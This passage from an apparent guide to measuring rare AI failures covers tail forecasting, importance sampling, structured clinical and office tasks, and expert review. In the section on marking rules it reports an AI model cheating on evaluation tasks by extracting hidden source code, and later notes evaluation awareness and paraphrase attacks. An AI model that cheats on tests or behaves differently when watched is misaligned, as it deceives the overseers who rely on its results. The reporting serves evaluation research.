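The worst of 100,000 real queries would therefore have about a 0.02 probability of producing the failure, although no test query exceeded roughly 0.001. The forecast is sensitive to the points used to fit it. If the value at the top 1 in 1,000 were 0.0005, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would drop from 0.02 to 0.006, and if it were 0.002, the forecast would rise to 0.06. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces such errors, but ten is still a small number of points.

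To estimate the chance that some user sees a failure, Jones and colleagues combine the probabilities for all the queries rather than using only the worst one. They use the same at-least-one calculation as before, except that each query has its own p. If 100,000 queries each had a 1 in 100,000 probability of failure, no single query would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

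To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test requests instead of only the highest-scoring ones. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

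The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a billion that should have been one in a million is off by a factor of 1,000, but few release decisions would depend on the difference.

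These forecasts were also for an easier quantity than a developer would want. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which can be computed from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, but a real failure can take thousands of forms. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the worst query would exceed a probability of 0.5.

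Jones and colleagues forecast failures only for models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which date from 2024, and their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked that. Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory in a more recent test on small open models and also got accurate forecasts, but their test was much easier. They forecast from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to the other 70%, only a little over twice as many, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides.

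The main obstacle is the number of answers required. With 100 samples per query, the smallest recordable probability above zero is 0.01, and a query with no failures has no usable score. The line needs ten queries with at least one failure each. Seeing failures at p = 0.0001, as in the example, takes around 10,000 answers per query, or 10 million for the whole test. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising queries early to reduce this number. A larger reduction is possible if the evaluator can estimate a small p without observing a failure.

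### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Direct sampling of a rare failure spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 if not. With k answers drawn from the unsafe model, the estimated failure rate of the model under test is

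(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In an invented example, the tested model fails once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe model fails half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 are failures. Each is on average 5,000 times less likely under the tested model, so each counts as 0.0002 of a failure. These add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the tested model's correct failure rate. Five hundred answers from the tested model would probably have contained no failures.

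Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by activation steering. They compare the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only query a commercial system cannot use it.

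They report that the method matches direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The evidence is good for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, but much weaker at 1 in 10,000. The direct counts used 10,000 answers per query, which at that rate contain one failure on average. A count of one is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out queries with no failures in the direct count, which would exclude 37% of queries with a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The direct counts for the remaining queries therefore tend to overestimate the true rate.

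A more serious risk is that the unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose that in half of the 1-in-10,000 failures the original model names the wrong unit and in half the wrong drug, and treat each kind of failure as a single answer. The unsafe model often gets the unit wrong but names the wrong drug only once in a million answers. Five hundred samples will almost certainly contain no wrong drug, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If a wrong drug appears, its weight is 0.00005/0.000001, or 50. Dividing that by the 500 samples adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is then about a thousand times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over endless repetitions would be exactly right, but an evaluator who runs it once will nearly always get a number that is too low.

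Reichherzer and colleagues found errors of this kind in practice. On one programming task, the programs they sampled from a less safe version of the model included none of the failing programs found by the direct count. Two forms of importance sampling gave failure rates that were 60 to 80 times too low. On another task with no overlap, one estimate was 11 times too high. They built their unsafe models differently from Angell and colleagues, and note that steering might have covered the missing failures. But they could measure the overlap only because they had the expensive direct counts. An evaluator who needs importance sampling doesn't have those counts, and so won't know which failures are missing from the unsafe model's samples.

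### The estimators of July to October 2026

Several research groups have since tried to make such estimates more efficient or safer. Some look for a better unsafe model. Others use no unsafe model and approach the failure in stages, replacing one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages, and they need only to send prompts and read responses. They studied excessively long answers, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 generated prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They added 900 small variations on those prompts to make a new set of 1,000, then repeated the process twice. The cutoff for the longest tenth of answers rose to 1,719 tokens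 in the second set and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth set, 33.5% of answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of such an answer is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 answers in total, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one answer that long.

In four checks on open models, the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. The method needs failures that can be ranked from mild to severe, as answer length can. A wrong dose often has no intermediate degrees of failure to guide the search.

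In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply stages to the answer instead of the prompt. They pause a large batch of partly written answers at intervals and group them by signals of how each is likely to continue, taken mostly from the model's internal representations. They copy answers in groups that have few, discard some in groups that have many, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Every word comes from the original model, so the method doesn't rely on a separate unsafe model that could introduce errors.

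Their test on toxic stories shows how noisy such estimates can be. The true rate was about 1.24 in 100,000, according to a million direct samples. One version of the method averaged 1.25 over 40 runs, with a reported spread of ±2.07, so a single run could be far off. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, the equivalent for direct sampling with the same 14,336 answers would be about 2.9. This is consistent with the reported finding that the method needs about half as many samples as direct sampling. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues had a spread of 3.72, worse than direct sampling. The true rate was itself estimated from only 13 toxic stories, so the small differences in average error between the methods mean little.

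One practical advantage of Liu and colleagues' approach is that old samples can often be reused when the definition of a failure changes. When they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, their estimates from the old samples stayed within a few per cent of the direct count for most versions of the method. But reused estimates from the steered model were 58% off under the widest definition, because that model had concentrated on the kind of story originally defined as toxic. Graders often revise their criteria after reading some failures, so the ability to reuse samples will matter in real evaluations.

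Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also work in stages, but they search over the model's internal activations. They estimated how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top choice, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the results are weak evidence about a modern assistant. They are most useful for choosing between estimators. Methods that search over inputs often found nothing and returned zero. An older method that works on activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, while the new method's estimates were closer on average but varied more. The new method mostly did better when errors in either direction were penalized equally, and the older one did better when underestimates were penalized much more. An evaluator should therefore decide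 how bad an underestimate would be before choosing a method, or she may be tempted to pick whichever gives the more reassuring estimate.

The other two groups work on the unsafe model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event. A penalty pulls the copy back towards the original so that it doesn't settle on one easy way of failing. They estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion, for which direct sampling would need about 100 billion answers to achieve a standard error of a tenth of the rate. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples after training were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Most of these events were appearances of a particular token, which the researchers chose because they could calculate the true rate. A harmful answer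 is harder to define in a form that training can use.

Reichherzer and colleagues start from a situation that developers often face. They had fine-tuned a model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and wanted to know whether the training had made the unsafe comparison rarer. Two thousand outputs from each version typically contained no failures, so the versions looked the same. Their method, ALE, takes the change that the training made to the token probabilities and pushes the model in the opposite direction until failures are common. On the scale they use for the push, α, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, a rate of 12%. The token probabilities of those failures also give the slope s, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. The estimate at any other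 setting β is then

P(β) = P(4.5) × exp[(β − 4.5) × s]

With an invented slope of 2, the original model would fail 15 times in a million and the fine-tuned model 2 times. A slope of 1.8 would make the estimate for the original model about two and a half times higher, so the extrapolation depends heavily on the line staying straight. It usually did in the tests, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. On the programming task where importance sampling was off by a factor of 60 or more, ALE was 31% too high. Its two worst estimates were about an eighth of the direct count and five times the direct count.

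The table compares the methods, with the one from April for reference.

| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues (April) | Weights | 500 to 1,000 answers per query, after tuning | Close to direct counts for most queries, with weak evidence below 1 in 1,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu (July) | Internal activations | No full answers to generate, but many search steps | Low bias but wide scatter, on tiny models |
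| Eshra and colleagues (September) | Prompts and responses only | 200 to 3,700 answers | Averages inside the direct interval in four checks |
| Yang and colleagues (September) | Weights and a signal for training | A training run, then 128 answers per estimate | Factor of about 16 for 95% of estimates below 1 in 10 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues (October) | Token probabilities of two versions | 1,024 graded answers, plus an ungraded scan | Within a factor of three for 37 of 41 |
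| Liu and colleagues (October) | Internal representations | 14,336 answers at a rate near 1 in 100,000 | Spread between runs larger than the estimate |

The errors aren't directly comparable, because each group chose its own failures and models. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a round of safety training worked should probably try ALE first, since she already has both versions of the model. An outside evaluator without access to the weights can use only repeated sampling, the Gumbel-tail forecast and staged searches over prompts. Only Eshra and colleagues tested commercial models from 2026. The others used small open models and short answers, and Angell and colleagues leave reasoning models and longer conversations to future work.

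Every method in the table also depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, no sampling technique can establish that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, because false alarms would outnumber real failures by ten to one. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that a program can check. For medical advice, someone would first have to measure the grader's false-alarm rate, which could take more work than estimating the failure rate.

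### When real queries differ from test queries

The Gumbel-tail forecast assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it is false. Importance sampling on a fixed query doesn't need the assumption, but its result applies only to that query. An evaluator who uses a set of such results to predict what users will experience has to make the same assumption.

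The health assistant's dose test had no ages in months, so a forecast based on it could be far off. As an invented example, suppose the forecast for 100,000 queries is a worst-case probability of 0.02, but one real query in 1,000 gives a child's age in months and the assistant gets the dose wrong in half of those. Then about 100 of 100,000 real queries would give an age in months, and about 50 of those would get a wrong dose. The forecast could not have included these errors, however well the line fitted, because the test had no queries of this kind.

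If the test includes such questions but in the wrong proportion, the evaluator can correct for this by weighting each query, just as importance sampling weights each answer. Suppose that ages in months make up 1 in 20 of the test queries and 1 in 1,000 of the real ones. Each of these age questions then counts as 0.001/0.05, or a fiftieth of a query, and each other question counts as slightly more than one. Without this correction, the test would make the problem look more common than it is. The evaluator needs a rough idea of what users send to make the correction.

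Eshra and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how much the choice of queries matters. Their prompts are strings of 40 tokens, generated at random with the help of a small language model. When they swapped that model for another, the estimated failure rates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 generated more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of the other. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but the researchers warn against reading them as estimates for deployment. A report that gives a rate for a rare failure should always state which queries the rate refers to.

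For ordinary use, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small trial release. This works less well for attackers, who change their requests when one fails. In the paraphrase experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about twice in 10,000 attempts, but the most effective of 25 rewordings got a harmful answer 45% of the time. An attacker who tries all 25 will probably get a harmful answer, even if a forecast from the original wordings made the request look safe.

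## Structured tasks

In a structured task, each step affects what the system faces next. Testing whether an assistant can handle the emergency that comes up late in the hypothetical health conversation requires such a task, because the assistant has to notice a new symptom, ask about it and drop the previous subject. A question about a dose is easier because one message contains everything the assistant needs.

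Medical schools already examine students this way. Written exams do not reliably predict how well someone will treat patients, so schools also hold an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of timed stations, as *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes. At each station, a trained actor plays a patient with a particular complaint. An examiner watches the candidate take a history or examine the patient, and marks the performance against a detailed checklist. The school can choose an illness that a student might not see for years on a ward. This raises the earlier formula's r, the share of trials that contain the triggering circumstances.

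### Building a task

An evaluator building stations for an AI system has to choose the scenario, the starting state, the tools or people available to the system, the marking scheme and the number of repeats. Two recent evaluations differ greatly in these choices. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) put Google's medical system AMIE through an OSCE by video call. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 office tasks for AI agents.

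| Part of the task | Clinical station (Nagda and colleagues) | Office task (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A patient with a set complaint and a known diagnosis | A bank employee wants access to an internal application |
| Starting state | The history and symptoms that the actor has learned | Records of staff, approvals and existing access |
| Tools and people | A video call with a professional actor | Tools that read and change the records, and a language model playing the employee |
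| Marking | A doctor fills in a 20-point checklist for that scenario | Programs check the final records, and every check must pass |
| Repeats | One consultation per scenario for each kind of candidate | 20 attempts per model |

In the office tasks, the simulated employee reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them, so an agent that acts before asking will fail. The software also restores the records before each attempt. Otherwise, any changes from the first attempt would carry over to the second, making it a different task.

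Li and colleagues grade the final records because there are often several correct ways to reach them. Singapore AISI similarly says that grading the exact sequence of steps suits an agent with a fixed workflow, but can wrongly fail a more open-ended agent that reaches the goal by another route. It also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. Many of the failed attempts in Thinkingbox ended normally, after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a grader who read only the agent's closing message could easily have passed them.

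The evaluator can also build rare conditions into a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs each task normally and then again with tools that time out or return errors, with data fields in a different order, or with reworded instructions. The paper found that, across 15 models and two benchmarks, reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen.

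### How AMIE did at the stations

Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE with ten primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, using 15 actors. Twenty other doctors marked the consultations. AMIE earned 83% of the checklist points and the primary care doctors earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the primary care doctors.

The largest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. The doctors often relied on questions, while AMIE routinely talked patients through physical tests. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the doctors were following habits from their clinics, where they would examine the patient in person, and say it is still unclear how many of these remote examinations are clinically necessary. Part of AMIE's lead may therefore come from how many points the checklist gave for examination. The doctors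 also had to keep their cameras off, and the markers could hear which voice was synthetic.

In a third set of consultations, AMIE handled the same 100 cases by text chat, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as on video. On the full checklist, the text version scored 75%, eight points lower than the video version, and the gap was widest for observation and examination. A closed-book test that marked only the diagnosis would have found little difference between the two versions.

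For rare failures, the markers' comments are more useful than the averages. In one consultation the patient moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE didn't notice. In some others it gave no advice about red flags, the symptoms that call for urgent care. On a 20-point checklist, a candidate who omits only the red-flag warning can still score 95%. An evaluator who cares about missed emergencies should separately report how many consultations included one. Even if none did in 100 consultations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

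### When members of the public use the model

Professional actors know their symptoms and describe them well, which real patients often don't. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

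Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later used GPT-4o to simulate the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
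|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. This may be partly because, in the transcripts, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, compared with 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then included one in their final answer. Roughly half of the drop from 94.7% to under 34.5% therefore occurred before the model made a useful suggestion, and the rest afterwards.

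In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can mean bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o sent one, who had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to emergency care. It told the other, who hadn't mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room, though a doctor would probably have asked about it.

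The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists more conditions has a better chance of including a correct one. But this can't explain the results for level of care, where everyone chose a single option.

Exam scores didn't predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

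Simulated users were not a much better guide. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real participants varied far more. For level of care, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated users was only an estimated 2 to 3 points easier for people, compared with 10 points if simulated users had been a perfect guide. For naming conditions, the estimate showed no relationship. Each estimate is based on ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

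The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. An evaluator can still use simulated users to run many conversations cheaply, if real people also try a sample of the same scenarios.

Varying the simulated users also helps. The patients in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) have different personalities, and this made a large difference for one of the 12 health agents, built on Qwen3-Next-80B. With anxious patients, its clinical safety score fell below the pass mark, a problem that a test with only calm patients would have missed. This was possibly because the agent offered stock reassurance instead of checking for a crisis. No other agent fell below the mark with any personality.

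### Success on every attempt

Someone who relies on an agent for the same job every week needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of customer-service tasks, introduced a score that measures the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, this chance is pᵏ, so a system that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

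Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in the share of tasks they complete on all eight attempts. If a system has a 95% chance of success on every task, that share is about 66%. If it always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the share is 95%.

To estimate the score, suppose an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c succeed. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

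C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%, since the failure must be one of the two attempts left out. Putting 0.9 into pᵏ would give 43%. Over many tests, that shortcut overestimates the score.

In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are usually far from independent. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed only 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times. On the tasks it didn't pass every time, it succeeded 36% of the time on average. Kimi K3 was only 9 points behind on single attempts (57.4%) but 30 points behind on all 20 (17.6%). In one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored the same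 for succeeding at least once in three attempts as for succeeding in all three, so it either passed each task all three times or failed it all three times.

The all-of-k score can still miss rare failures when k is small. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 99.2% chance of eight successes in a row. Even if a system succeeds 20 times in a row on a single task, the upper limit on its failure rate for that task is about 14%. Pooling all the tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed 20 times would give a much lower limit, but a misleading one, because the evaluator would have chosen those tasks for their lack of failures.

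### The worst of several answers

Many tasks are graded on a scale instead of pass or fail. For these, evaluators can use worst of k, the expected lowest score among k answers. For example, if a model answers a question ten times and scores 80 on nine answers and 20 on the other, its average is 74. Five answers picked at random have an even chance of including the bad one, so the worst of five averages 50. The worst of all ten is 20.

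*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied this measure to 60 medical cases with ten answers each. At k = 10, MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored about a third below its average, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B scored two-thirds below theirs.

The best-known medical test with a worst-of-k score is OpenAI's HealthBench. It falls between a closed-book test and a structured task because the model replies to a realistic health conversation, but the patient doesn't respond. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors helped create 5,000 such conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, and GPT-4.1 marks the replies. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than the average. For a model that averages 0.60, as OpenAI's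 o3 did, that would mean a worst-case score of about 0.40. Comparing this with the other test would also require the same k, since the worst score usually falls as k rises.

Most HealthBench figures that developers have published in 2026 are averages. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives 65.1 out of 100 for its own model and 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 Instant level with the company's frontier models on a set of health evaluations, but gives no worst-of-k score. Averages can also fall from one model to its successor. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses only the mental-health conversations, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 and its successor Kimi K3 scored 0.568.

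An average score can hide a decline on some cases. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that one round of training raised the average score of Cura 1T, a medical model, from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench with clinicians' questions. But the model's score fell by 0.252 on a subset of the cases, and the developers reversed the round. They had also sampled several answers to each question and found that the best scored close to the average. The model consistently left out required points, so picking the best of more answers would not have helped much.

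### How the marking rule changes the result

A model may also complete a task by breaking the task's rules. In another invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the evaluator discards the three cheating attempts.

This problem dominated an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.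 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule is sensible for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats more on hard tasks.

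None of the three figures gives the rate of cheating, which may be the failure a safety evaluator most wants to measure. Cheating needs a separate count, which should be reported with the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions because METR warns that the rate may also depend on them.

Harmful answers need their own count because an average can hide them. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical averages, 67.1% and 66.8%. But 27.0% of Sonnet's answers contained unsafe advice or an unsafe omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because good results elsewhere could hide the fact that an agent causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. They apply a separate constraint to any deterioration in safety.

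### What structured tasks miss

Realistic tasks are expensive, so evaluators usually have few of them. The Oxford study had ten scenarios. PhysicianBench, which tests agents on medical records, has 100 cases across 21 specialties according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an average of fewer than five per specialty. Repeating each task more times doesn't make up for having few tasks. Kaur's correction for families of similar questions also applies to repeated attempts at one task. If an evaluator runs ten tasks 20 times each and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 200 attempts count as about 19 independent ones. That correlation is plausible, since Claude Opus 5's results in Thinkingbox imply a correlation of at least 0.4.

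Some circumstances also cannot be staged. Nagda and colleagues could use only conditions that an actor can imitate, and they excluded children and skin diseases. A separate test with short recordings exposed weaknesses that the consultations might never have revealed. AMIE scored 88% on recognising pain behaviour but 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes. For signs like these, recordings of real patients are probably better than actors.

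Most structured tasks are short. AMIE's consultations lasted about nine minutes, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench tasks also take minutes. Some failures may emerge only over much longer runs in real use, and METR notes that OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring its internal deployments. Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, since METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

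The users in these tasks are easier to deal with than many real users. Thinkingbox's simulated customers cooperate and never change their goal. AMIE's actors were trained to present their symptoms consistently, but Nagda and colleagues cite research finding that patients describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to an AI. Evaluators can script users who contradict themselves or give up halfway, but they can only script difficult behaviour that someone has thought of.

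Checklists have the same limitation, but to a lesser degree when the result is a set of records. A program can compare the records before and after an attempt and flag any change the task didn't call for, even if nobody predicted that mistake. Conversations have no equivalent check, so the "other" category on the grading form matters more for them.

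## Expert review

A doctor who reads a conversation may notice a mistake that no checklist covers, which is the main reason to pay for her time. Evaluators use experts in three ways. In free probing, which includes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), experts ask the system questions of their own choosing. In blind rating, they score a sample of outputs without knowing which system wrote each one. In close reading, they read whole conversations that a program, a model or a user has flagged as suspicious.

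### What each form can find

An expert who probes freely can base each question on the previous answer, and so find failures that nobody might have thought to test for. Suppose a pharmacist mentions St John's wort to the health assistant and gets no warning that the herb weakens many medicines. She tries two other herbal products, then calls all three "medicines", and finds that the assistant checks for interactions only when the user says that word.

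The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this freedom to adapt as a key advantage of red teaming over fixed benchmarks. The same freedom makes the results hard to reproduce, because they vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. A red team that finds nothing has shown little unless its report describes all four.

Choosing the right people matters most for failures that only some would recognise. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, points out that AI systems serve users in dozens of languages, and that a company's testers probably don't speak all of them fluently. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is still limited to English. Outside doctors, lawyers and speakers of other languages can fill some of these gaps, though in-house teams usually have deeper access to the system.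 Such people are still needed when programs generate attacks automatically. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that human experts must write the first examples in any field that has no data or templates yet.

Blind rating is better for comparing systems, since a reviewer's verdict can depend on which system she believes wrote the draft (the section on measuring misses gives an example). Blind rating can also expose a gap in the rating form. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented mental-health messages without knowing which of four models had written them. One scale covered boundaries and ethical disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave high marks on that scale only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised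 that so few did. An operator who reads only the average score would not learn that this reminder was usually missing.

Close reading finds failures that aren't visible in any single message. OpenAI notes in a post on sensitive conversations that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. The same is true of more mundane failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one scenario, a customer says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, then asks to confirm her order anyway. To judge the agent's next step, a reader has to compare it with what is already in the cart.

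An automatic check decided whether the agent passed. It flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, while human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A model also graded the conversations, but its form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across the project fitted none of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the confirmation step, and scored 113 of them under brand voice. People had to read the conversations to discover that the form lacked a category. The model's scores also had no effect on the automatic check, which failed the agent only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard rule. The test conversations deliberately included many awkward orders, and a single analyst decided what counted as a defect in the batch of 100, so the percentages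 won't transfer to other systems.

### Choosing what the experts read

If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, an expert who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Rates this low are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates of how often users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
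|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures use slightly different definitions, since the one for messages also includes implicit signs. All of these figures measure how often a situation arises in which the model could fail, which is r in the earlier formula. Failures must be rarer, because the model answers many of these messages acceptably. A clinician would have to read about 10,000 random messages to see one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult cases, and warns that error rates on these do not represent ordinary use.

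The usual solution is a screening grader, a program or model that reads every conversation and flags suspicious ones for the experts. Suppose it catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity), wrongly flagging the other 0.1%. In a million conversations, it would do the following.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
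| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |

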